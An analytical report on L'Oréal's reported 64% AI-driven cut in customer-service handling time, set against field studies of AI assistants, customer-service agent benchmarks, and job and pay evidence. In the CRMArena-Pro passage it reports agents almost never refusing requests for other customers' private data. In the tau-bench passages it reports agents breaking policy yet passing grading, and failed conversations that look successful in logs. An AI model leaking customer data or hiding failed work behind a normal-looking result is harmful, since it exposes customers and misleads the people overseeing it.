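L'Oréal presented its use of AI to investors in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026, an obvious occasion to publish customer service results. ABC Bourse's *L'Oréal mise gros sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a French financial news article on how bank analysts reacted, contains no customer service figure. The closest figure is Barclays' forecast that AI could reduce the whole group's costs by about 5%. Barclays thinks L'Oréal would rather spend the savings on increasing sales than keep them all as profit.

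People who attended may have heard more, because L'Oréal chose not to broadcast the whole meeting. Barclays's explanation was that a broadcast would have shown competitors how far behind they were. A copy of L'Oréal's *Financial Calendar* from 5 December lists no event or document for the two days. But its list of past events ends in July 2026 and omits the usual October sales results, so the page may have been out of date.

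The savings in customer service may also be too small to interest investors, even if the change is large for the advisers. If L'Oréal handles 1,000 cases a day and an adviser's time costs €30 an hour, the 64% cut is worth about €0.8 million a year. With ten times as many cases, it is worth about €8 million, or about 0.02% of L'Oréal's 2025 sales of €44.05 billion.

Growth in online sales could make the cut in handling time matter more. Barclays put that growth at 18% since January, almost twice the market's rate. Online sales now bring in 31% of L'Oréal's revenue, and according to the bank, management expects the share to approach 50% in the longer term. If customer questions also grew by 18%, the 1,000 daily cases would become 1,180. Answering the extra 180 would take 21 hours of work a day at seven minutes each, or 7.5 hours at 2.5 minutes each.

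L'Oréal spent more than €1.5 billion on technology and IT in 2025, about 3.4% of its sales, according to *L'Oréal zet in op AI, van laboratorium tot reclamecampagne* in the Belgian retail magazine Gondola. It is unknown how much of that went to AI or to customer service. ABC Bourse put L'Oréal's bill for tokens, the small units of text by which AI suppliers charge, at around €10 million a year, less than 1% of its 2025 technology spending. It is unclear whether the €10 million includes the AI inside products like Salesforce's, which L'Oréal may pay for through other fees. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies worried that the token bill could grow and reduce the savings.

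L'Oréal is more forthcoming about AI in other parts of the business. Its chief digital and marketing officer, Asmita Dubey, told Fortune that almost 20% of its marketing investment is now "AI-led" (Cassidy, 2026, *As AI reshapes the consumer journey, L’Oréal is rethinking its marketing engine*). Little of that money may go to AI itself, since software may only decide where the advertisements run. According to du Retail, L'Oréal's laboratories tested three times as many molecules and cut development time by a factor of four. Like the 64%, these laboratory figures are before-and-after claims, but L'Oréal makes them under its own name.

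Most of L'Oréal's other AI figures measure usage. *Beauty Tech acceleration with AI*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, reports that more than 60,000 employees use L'Oréal GPT, its internal chatbot. Du Retail's slides from April 2026 give a figure of 56,000 employees, of whom 21,000 use it daily. The number changes by a factor of almost three depending on whether "using" means at least once or every day. Neither document includes a handling time for customer service.

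## Studies of service staff working with AI

Researchers have compared customer service advisers with and without AI at other companies, but nobody has published such a comparison for L'Oréal. In the three studies that timed whole conversations, the average time saved ranged from 1% to 9%, far below L'Oréal's 64%. L'Oréal's figure could still be right, because the software did different jobs and the companies timed different things.

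### A software company's support desk

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 advisers at a large American company that sells business software. Most of the advisers worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from American small business owners by chat. An AI assistant suggested replies and links to help pages, which advisers could use, edit or ignore.

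The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once because only two trainers ran the training sessions and the budget capped the number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had the assistant, and by January 2021 about 70% did.

This staggered rollout let the economists use a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how an adviser's results changed after she got the assistant and subtracted the change over the same months among advisers without it. They also adjusted for each adviser's time in the job.

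These adjustments substantially lowered the estimated effect of the assistant. Advisers resolved about 2.0 issues an hour before they got the assistant and 2.5 afterwards, a rise of 25%, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit the assistant with a rise of only 15%. Average chat time fell from about 40 minutes to 35, or 12.5%, and they credit the assistant with a cut of 8.5%. A simple before-and-after comparison like L'Oréal's would have overstated the time saved by nearly half. Purely as an illustration, if the 64% were inflated in the same proportion, the real cut would be about 44%.

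The 15% and the 8.5% measure different things:

issues resolved per hour = chats finished per hour × share of chats resolved

Before they had the AI assistant, advisers finished 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or about 2.0 issues an hour. The average chat behind these figures took 43 minutes, so an adviser taking one at a time would have finished only 1.4 an hour. Advisers must therefore have had about 1.7 chats open at once. The assistant shortened the average chat by 3.7 minutes, enough for advisers to finish 9% more chats an hour. They actually finished 15% more because they also handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved hardly changed.

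L'Oréal's 64% cut in handling time is best compared with the 8.5% figure, which also measures time saved. The 15% figure is a rise in output, and the equivalent rise at L'Oréal would be up to 180%, because an adviser there could finish at most 2.8 times as many cases.

### Beginners gain most

The least skilled fifth of the software company's advisers resolved 36% more issues an hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change. Advisers with the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as others did after more than six. (Older articles may give 14% as the average gain and 34% for novices, which are the figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper.)

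Beginners probably gained most because the supplier trained the assistant on past customer chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Its suggestions to beginners therefore resembled what the best advisers would have written, so the best advisers themselves got little from it that was new to them.

Software failures made it possible to test whether beginners had learned from the assistant. When it went down for a few minutes or hours, advisers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Advisers who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. The failures were rare and the estimates are noisy, but the results suggest that advisers kept some of what they learned.

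For the most skilled advisers, handling time stayed the same, while the share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the AI's suggestions distracted these advisers or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

Managers in the study chose who got the assistant first and may have favoured stronger staff. The economists tested for this by using the date when anyone on an adviser's team first got access, and found almost the same effect on handling time. The technology's age is a more serious limit for a reader in 2026, because the assistant used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that an assistant can help, but it can't show how much a current one would help.

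### Faster replies that looked like a bot's

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School studied a similar tool at another company between December 2020 and November 2021. Their paper, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, also relies on a staggered rollout, in which the company switched the tool on for advisers on many different dates until all of them had it.

The researchers found no statistically significant link between an adviser's experience, speed or workload and the date she got the tool, but with so few advisers this is a fairly weak test. Staff who worked only on chat got the tool about 29 days earlier than those who also worked in other channels, though the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

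*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study of 138 advisers and more than 250,000 conversations. Advisers with the tool replied to each message 22% faster. They also sent more messages, so whole conversations didn't necessarily become 22% shorter. The estimated cut in reply time for a hypothetical adviser on her first day was 70%. This is close to L'Oréal's 64%, but it measures the wait for each reply instead of the work on a whole case, and it applies only to a complete beginner.

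Replies written with the tool were also better, showing more empathy and containing more information. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended up in a noticeably better mood, but the mood of those complaining again about the same problem barely improved. The cause was often something like repeated delivery failures, which no reply could fix. L'Oréal's advisers may run into the same limit, since they get many questions about late parcels.

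Very fast replies could also bother customers who reached an adviser after a chatbot had failed to help them. These customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and a longer delay improved their mood. Customers of YSL Beauty and Kiehl's may also go from an AI agent to a very fast adviser.

Zhang and Narayandas ran a field study at a meal delivery company for *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*. They found that AI improved the mood of advisers who only handled chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, apparently because they had got used to the help and missed it in those channels.

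### Two experiments at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. The work was similar to L'Oréal's. Customers asked about returns, refunds, exchanges and shipping fees, and the average chat lasted just under eight minutes.

For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 advisers chosen at random from 5,940 who had been in the job for less than a year. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Advisers with and without the assistant handled about 2.56 million chats in total. Random assignment gives stronger evidence than a staggered rollout in which managers choose the order, because only chance decides who gets the tool.

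Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or less than six seconds. One reason is that advisers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% never used it. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of actual use. On an average day, an adviser with access used the assistant in a little over a quarter of her chats. If that much use saves about 1%, using it in every chat should save about four times as much, and the researchers estimated 4.2%. This estimate assumes that the tool had no effect on advisers who ignored it, and those who never used it showed no significant change.

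Even 4.2% is small, mainly because the assistant worked on a short part of the chat. Identifying the customer's problem took 36 of the 466 seconds, so making this step instant would have shortened the chat by only 8%. Advisers also needed approval from sellers or other systems for some solutions, and a suggested sentence doesn't speed that up.

Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at almost 40%. The assistant helped advisers explain Alibaba's rules, but it gave them no new power to offer refunds the rules didn't allow.

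As at the software company, the best advisers did worse with the assistant. Access to it lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the fifth who were rated highest before the trial, and slightly increased their repeat contacts. These advisers used the assistant less than anyone else, so they probably weren't trusting it blindly. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted their routine. When they used it, they spent more time away in other chats and took longer to come back. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall in ratings.

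*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in August 2024. In chats that Alibaba considered suitable, an AI agent answered customers while an adviser watched and could take over. A randomly chosen control group of advisers handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data were suitable for the agent.

Average chat time fell by 3.2% overall and by 16.8% in the suitable chats. Customers rated those chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The advisers' remaining chats became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, perhaps because the advisers could give them more attention.

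The agent finished 35% of its chats without any help, and these were 64.6% shorter than similar chats in the control group. The match with L'Oréal's 64% is a coincidence, but the only saving of this size for whole conversations came from chats in which no adviser wrote anything. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

The 64.6% is also less reliable than the experiment's other results, because nobody can know in advance which chats an agent will finish alone, and those chats are probably the easiest. The researchers matched each of them with a chat in the control group on 12 characteristics, but two chats about a refund can look the same in the records and still differ a lot in difficulty.

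When an adviser had to take over from the AI agent, the chat took longer than if she had handled it from the start. It took 19% longer when the agent had met a question it couldn't handle, though quality did not suffer. When the software called her in because the customer was already upset, the chat took 41% longer and ratings fell by 0.93 points. Advisers also put less effort into these chats, replying more slowly and writing less. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who worked on both Alibaba studies, warns that an adviser may not be able to rescue a chat once the customer is this unhappy. Advisers did better when they stepped in on their own initiative, before the software raised an alarm.

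### Why L'Oréal's figure is so much larger

| Study | What the AI did | When | Time saved | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies and help pages | 2020–21 | 8.5% of handling time | Unchanged on average, slightly worse among the best advisers |
| *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* | Suggested replies | 2021 | 22% of the wait for each reply | Better, but hardly for repeat complaints |
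| Ni and colleagues | Suggested a diagnosis and a solution | Early 2024 | 1.1% of chat time with access, 4.2% with use | Slightly higher ratings, worse among the best advisers |
| *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* | Answered some customers under supervision | August 2024 | 3.2% of chat time | Lower ratings where the agent answered |
| L'Oréal | Drafts replies and carries out tasks | Reported 2026 | 64% of handling time | Not published |

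The most convincing explanation is that L'Oréal's assistant removes on-screen work as well as typing. The three assistants in the table suggested wording, and one also linked to documents, but none carried out tasks such as issuing a discount code. Taobao's advisers already had the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies beside the chat, so an assistant could save them less searching.

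If drafted replies save L'Oréal's advisers 8.5% of their handling time, as the suggestions did at the software company, they account for 0.6 of the original seven minutes. The other 3.9 minutes saved must then come from something else, and using fewer screens could account for much of that. Drafts may also save L'Oréal more than 8.5%, because a full email takes longer to write than a line of chat.

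How time is measured also affects the comparison. In the Taobao assistant trial, customers' pauses before replying added up to 261 seconds per chat, and advisers' pauses added up to 171. Instant replies from advisers would have shortened the average chat by only 37%, so a 64% cut would also require fewer messages. L'Oréal probably measured working time on emails and similar cases, which leaves out the customer's pauses. This difference explains little of the gap, however, because using the Taobao assistant cut advisers' own reply time by only 5.7%, compared with 4.2% for chat time.

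Better models probably helped L'Oréal, though nobody has tested how much. In the studies, newer technology didn't save more time. Alibaba's 2024 assistant saved less than the 2020 GPT-3 assistant, so what a company uses the model for seems to matter more than the model's age. Still, a better model writes more drafts worth sending. Advisers at the software company adopted only 38% of suggestions. The fifth who followed them most closely resolved about 25% more issues per hour, compared with 10% more for the fifth who followed them least. Recent models are also much better at choosing and running actions in other software, and L'Oréal couldn't have replaced 15 screens with a sentence without that ability.

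Simpler cases are a poor explanation for L'Oréal's larger saving. Taobao's chats were about as long as L'Oréal's cases and covered similar problems, yet Taobao's time saving was the smallest. At the software company, the AI assistant shortened chats by around 10% for the most common topics and 14% for moderately rare ones. An assistant can add less to an easy question when the adviser already knows the answer.

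Selective publication certainly contributes to the difference between vendor and academic results, since Salesforce picks its success stories. Academic studies are also subject to selection because they depend on firms that agree to share their data, but researchers have reported results as small as 1.1%, which a vendor would be unlikely to advertise. However, selection can't explain how L'Oréal's advisers saved several minutes per case.

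A company whose advisers mostly chat live and already have the information they need on one screen should therefore plan for a cut in handling time closer to 5 or 10% from drafted replies. It should also track the quality of its best advisers' work separately, because a good average can hide a decline.

### Where the saved time goes

A company can use saved time to employ fewer advisers, possibly without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre staff leave each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring could halve a team in less than a year. The people who lose out would be those who were never hired, and they would be hard to find in layoff counts.

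Saved time can also shorten queues. Suppose ten advisers have 300 emails to answer. At seven minutes per email, the last customer gets an answer after three and a half hours. At 2.5 minutes, she gets it after an hour and a quarter. Most of that gain disappears if the company keeps only four advisers, because she then waits a little over three hours.

Advisers can instead spend the time saved on the customer they are already helping. Something like this happened in Zhang and Narayandas's study, where advisers used the faster drafting to send more messages.

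L'Oréal hasn't said clearly which of these it chose. The deeper engagement it says it wants could mean longer conversations, more conversations or both.

The 2.5-minute average includes any extra time that advisers now spend engaging more deeply in those cases. So unless L'Oréal records that work elsewhere, most of the saved time hasn't gone back into the same conversations and must have gone into other cases, other tasks, quieter shifts or fewer paid hours.

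Who benefits from the time saved also depends on how a company pays its advisers. Alibaba paid its advisers partly per chat, and during the supervised experiment it paid them the same for suitable chats whether they or the agent handled them. Under this system, advisers who complete more chats earn more until the company lowers the rate. At the software company, managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of an adviser's pay. An assistant could raise that pay at first, but the company could also raise the targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so they couldn't tell which happened.

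### What has happened to jobs and pay

The broadest evidence on pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including customer support. Their late-2024 survey has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

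The Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and its data were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings earned no more and worked no fewer hours. No occupation showed a significant effect. Denmark is a reasonable place to look for such effects, because its employers can hire and dismiss fairly easily and most of the workers studied negotiate their pay every year.

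Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. That fits office workers with varied jobs better than customer service advisers, whose next task is usually another case.

The Danish result also applies less directly to L'Oréal because it mostly concerns general chatbots, which save far less time than L'Oréal reports for its assistant. The 2% upper limit is an average across all 11 occupations, so the effect in customer support alone could be larger.

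In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The payroll records they studied showed no such decline for more experienced workers in the same occupations. ADP Research, part of the payroll company that supplied the data, named customer support and software development as examples of these occupations.

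The economists updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026 with data up to June. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, and the gap had widened steadily since the first version. Experienced workers still showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. The 19% covers all exposed occupations, so the figure for customer service could be higher or lower.

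This pattern is consistent with companies hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff. It is a little surprising because beginners gained the most in the studies of AI assistants, and a beginner who becomes productive in two months instead of six should be more attractive to hire. But if every adviser can handle more cases, a company needs fewer new ones, and its cheapest option is to leave vacancies unfilled.

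AI agents may also take away the work beginners used to learn from. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales experiment with 40 staff and 3,144 customers in which AI did the routine first step and filtered out uninterested customers. Skilled staff gained most, while weaker staff became slower because the cases left for them were harder. L'Oréal's order agent could have a similar effect on new advisers at YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, though the AI assistant counteracts this by helping them write.

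Humlum and Vestergaard respond directly to the American study. They found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was not concentrated in workplaces that had taken up AI chatbots. Workplaces that encouraged their staff to use chatbots hired and lost young workers at much the same rate as those that didn't. This is a serious objection, because if chatbots were replacing young staff, the decline would be expected to show up first in the companies using them.

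Comparing companies that use chatbots with companies that don't doesn't settle whether AI reduces hiring, because AI could also reduce hiring at companies that don't use it, and the comparison would miss that. If customers ask ChatGPT how to apply a retinol cream, every beauty company gets fewer questions, whether or not it uses AI. Companies may also hold back on hiring because they expect to buy an AI agent next year. The American comparison between occupations, on the other hand, would mix AI's effect with the effects of any other trouble that hit software and customer support harder than, say, nursing.

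The Danish study's records end in December 2024, when few companies had AI agents that could close a case alone. The American study's records end 18 months later.

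## AI agents that answer customers directly

L'Oréal's order agent replies to shoppers without anyone checking its answers first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that software used this way has to be much more reliable than software that assists a person. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be useful to a person who catches its mistakes, but if it works alone, every mistake reaches a customer.

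### A simulated customer and a written policy

The best-known test of customer service agents is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that builds such agents for other businesses. It simulates an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a similar airline. In the shop, the agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records. A language model plays the customer.

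In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she must choose. She wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief. To pass, the agent must record the return of the water bottle, change nothing else and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

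Software marks each attempt by comparing the shop's database with the one correct result and searching the agent's messages for the required facts. This is quick and needs no human judgement, but an agent that breaks the policy by processing the return without asking Davis to confirm still passes. An agent that hands her over to a person fails because the water bottle is never returned, although a real shop might be quite happy with the handover.

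Like L'Oréal's agent, the software in the retail tasks has to work out what a customer wants, find the right order and follow the shop's rules. The tasks are mostly harder, though, because customers want to cancel, change, return or exchange purchases as well as ask about them.

### Eight successes in a row

A shop gets the same question thousands of times, so an agent that answers it correctly once isn't enough. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. Researchers estimate it by repeating each task. If an agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 attempts, the chance that two attempts picked from the ten were both successes is

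8/10 × 7/9 = 0.62, or 62%.

Now suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success at every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of eight successes in a row is

0.95^8 = 0.66, or 66%.

This is the lowest possible pass^8 for an agent that averages 95%. An agent that always succeeds at 95% of the tasks and always fails at the other 5% would have the same average but a pass^8 of 95%.

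Both agents would fail about 50 customers in every 1,000. The first could fail on any request, whereas the company could find out which requests the second gets wrong and send those straight to an adviser. The measure therefore shows how predictable the failures are, while the plain success rate shows how many to expect.

Real agents fall in between. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

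### How the models of 2026 do

Scores have risen since 2024. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks on the first attempt. Better marking may explain part of the rise. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a new version from March 2026, corrected tasks in all three areas.

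Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 26 sound airline tasks. Even recent models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next. For many models, rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning could also change the result, but they coped well with technical faults such as a tool that stopped responding. Handling varied wording matters more to a shop, because its engineers can repair a faulty tool but can't control how customers write.

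Agents most often broke the rule about correct charges and refunds. The newest models broke rules least often, and serious violations were rare.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models a larger test of 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, succeeding in 66.5% of its attempts. It succeeded in all 20 attempts at 47.5% of the tasks, which are the ones a company could have relied on it to do. Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, averaged 57.4% but succeeded in all 20 attempts at only 17.6% of the tasks.

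Only 98 of the 507 tasks concern retail. The rest include insurance claims and requests to IT departments, so the 66.5% figure does not predict results for a beauty shop. The test's more important result for L'Oréal is that many failed attempts ended normally, after the agent had made a valid change to the records. The log of such a conversation would contain a polite exchange, a completed action and no error message, so a company that only looks for error messages would count it as a success.

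### The size of the rulebook

Sierra's newer banking tasks are much harder than its retail tasks. The agent works for an invented bank with 698 internal documents, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced these tasks in March, when the best model passed about 25.5% of them. The score rose only to about 40% when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents, so finding the information was just part of the problem.

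Scores have since doubled, so figures from the spring are already badly out of date. GPT-5.5 reached 37.4%, with a 20.6% chance of four successes in a row. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score, 51.3%, according to the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test independently of Sierra. Even that model still fails about half of the tasks.

An agent's set-up matters as well as the model inside it. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to build customer service agents from the kinds of records a business keeps, such as handbooks, emails and old support chats, and then tested the agents on simulated customers.

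| Who built the agent | Retail conversations passed | Banking conversations passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| A human expert working with a model | 84.0% | 79.8% |

The retail policy contains 119 separate facts, such as a deadline or a fee, and the banking policy contains 2,969. The AI builders searched the banking files for keywords and opened fewer than 80 of roughly 1,700, so their agents lacked most of the rules. The human expert had an unfair advantage because they worked from the complete list of facts. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent can handle a complicated business fairly well once it has the right rules in a usable form.

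The AI builders could learn some rules only by asking a simulated client, and they rarely asked. Builders that asked the client nothing scored 0.16 out of 1 on average, and those that asked at least four questions scored 0.50. A real company's agent could easily miss rules in the same way if the people who set it up never talk to the advisers who know the exceptions.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), by Salesforce researchers, tests AI agents on 19 kinds of task in a Salesforce system filled with invented customers and sales records. Leading models completed about 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message, and about 35% when they had to ask for details over several messages. They did best at following set procedures, where the top models passed 83% of the single-message tasks.

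These scores come from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and are too old to show what a current agent can do. The confidentiality result may hold for longer. When someone asked for another customer's email address or order details, the models almost never refused. Explicitly instructing them to protect such data helped, but often made them worse at their ordinary work. A shop can avoid relying on the model to protect this data by giving the agent access only to one verified customer's orders.

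### Real people are harder to serve

In most of these tests a language model plays the customer, and simulated customers are easier to serve than people. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The gap is more informative than either rate because both groups faced the same tasks, including the faulty ones.

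About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. People were also less polite and more likely to blame the agent. A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a real one might just write that she needs help with a return. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for people on tau-bench. Shops should therefore expect lower success rates than the published scores, at least until they have tested the agent on their own customers.

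Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had solved the problem. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. The overall success rates were close, at about 64% by the software's ratings and 68% by the participants', but the two ratings differed for nearly half of the conversations.

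Neither method is clearly right. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that wrongly says it has arranged a refund. The software fails an agent that finds a different solution, even if the customer likes it just as well. The participants were also role-playing, with no parcel or money of their own at stake, so real customers may be less forgiving.

Phone calls are even harder for AI agents than text chats. In Sierra's tests, text agents that reason before they answer passed about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents passed 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. The voice agents' failures often began at the identity check, when they misheard a name or an email address. L'Oréal's order agent avoids this problem as long as shoppers type.

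### Salesforce's 84% and 5%

Salesforce uses Agentforce to answer its own customers' questions. According to EMARKETER's *Salesforce proves empathy at scale beats pure automation*, the agent handled more than a million chats in nine months and resolved 84% of the queries, but support cases fell by only 5%.

Both figures can be true if most of these people would never have opened a case. Someone who couldn't find a setting might once have searched the help pages, asked a colleague or given up. When the agent answers her question instead, Salesforce records a resolved query, but advisers have no less work than before.

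A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The agent resolved about 840,000 queries, and cases fell by only 5%. If every resolved query had replaced a case, Salesforce would previously have received 16.8 million cases in nine months, or about 60,000 a day. If it had received two million (an invented number), cases would have fallen by 100,000, and only about one resolved query in eight would have replaced a case.

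The 5% fall in cases may understate the agent's effect. If a growing customer base would have raised the number of cases by 10%, a 5% fall means the agent prevented about 14% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. The agent also started with 126 conversations a week and worked up to 45,000, so an average over the whole period would understate its later effect. Even so, a company deciding how many advisers it needs should look at the number of cases that still reach them, not the resolution rate.

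The same thing could happen at Kiehl's. A shopper who used to click the tracking link in her confirmation email may ask the agent instead, because the chat window is right there. The agent would then resolve many order questions but hardly shorten the advisers' queue.

EMARKETER credits part of Salesforce's success to an agent that apologises and recognises frustration. It also reports that Salesforce had forbidden the agent to mention competitors, which left it unable to help customers who wanted to connect their software to Microsoft Teams. The company replaced the ban with a looser guideline.

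### What counts as resolved

Resolution rates from different companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own definition. Suppose 100 shoppers ask an agent about their orders. The agent gives 55 the answer they need and hands 25 over to an adviser. Of the other 20, 12 give up and 8 leave but email an adviser the next day.

| What the company counts as resolved | Resolution rate |
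|---|---|
| Every conversation without a handover | 75% |
| No handover and no further contact within three days | 67% |
| The shopper got the answer she needed | 55% |
| The shopper clicked "yes, this helped" (suppose 20 do) | 20% |

The agent is the same in every row. The third definition is the one customers would care about, but a company can't easily measure it, because a satisfied shopper and one who has given up both close the window. The first is the easiest to measure and makes the agent look best. A company can even raise the rate under that definition by making its advisers harder to reach, since some of the 25 would then give up too.

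ITPro's *Marc Benioff’s agentic AI gambit is paying dividends* reported that, according to Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in the UK, the agent resolved 85% of conversations without a person and only 2% needed one. The other 13% were neither resolved nor in need of a person, perhaps because the customers left mid-conversation. If Salesforce counted every conversation that didn't need a person as resolved, its rate would be 98%, so its definition is apparently stricter than the one in the first row of the table.

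These are still a vendor's figures for its own product. Academic researchers calculated a much lower rate from the chat records of Alibaba's supervised agent, which finished 35% of chats alone.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the most famous claim of this kind. In February 2024 it announced that its AI agent had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month. It said customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11.

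That is a fall of at least 82%, larger than L'Oréal's 64%, but Klarna's figure is the time a customer spends on a request, while L'Oréal's is an adviser's working time. The agent probably also got the easier chats. For example, if two thirds of the chats used to take five minutes and the rest took 23, the average would have been 11 minutes. If the agent took over only the five-minute chats, the fair comparison would be between five minutes and two, a cut of 60%.

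In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna kept the AI agent but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna itself reported both the original time saving and the later decline in quality, though a company has less reason to exaggerate the decline.

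In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that it hadn't considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

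The bot could have answered 2,000 calls a week while total calls rose by more than that. As with Salesforce's cases, the number of staff a company needs depends on the calls that still reach people. The union was not neutral, but its members could see the queue, and the bank's retreat suggests they were right about it.

### An outsider's visit to three agents

Most published results for Agentforce come from Salesforce or its customers. *Are Agentforce Agents as Powerful as Salesforce Claims?* (Semjonova, 2025) gives a rare outside view from a reporter who used the agents. At Williams Sonoma, an American kitchenware seller, she asked an agent called Olive for help with a Dutch oven, a heavy cooking pot. Olive listed several in order of price. When she asked it to pick one, it repeated "please choose one from above", then said it couldn't recommend a specific pot. It also couldn't put one in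 her basket. But when she asked about gift wrapping and delivery before Thanksgiving, it recognised that it didn't have the answers and referred her to a person.

Semjonova was disappointed by the modest agent she found on Pandora's British contact page. Salesforce told her that the jeweller has two agents. Clara answers general questions and "where is my order?" in North America and the UK, while Gemma, the personal shopper, had so far gone live only in Australia. Semjonova had therefore probably used Clara, which was doing roughly what Pandora had built it to do, and this would partly explain her disappointment.

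Clara is the closest known agent to L'Oréal's order agent, but Semjonova didn't report trying it on a real order. One visit to each shop is also too few to measure how often an agent succeeds, though it can reveal, as a resolution rate can't, that an agent lacks an ability a company has demonstrated on stage.

### Asking about a parcel and handing over a purse

Customers may not want an AI agent even if it works. In its coverage of L'Oréal's plans, PYMNTS cited a finding from its research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, that shoppers accept help from AI but only 24% would let an agent shop and pay for them.

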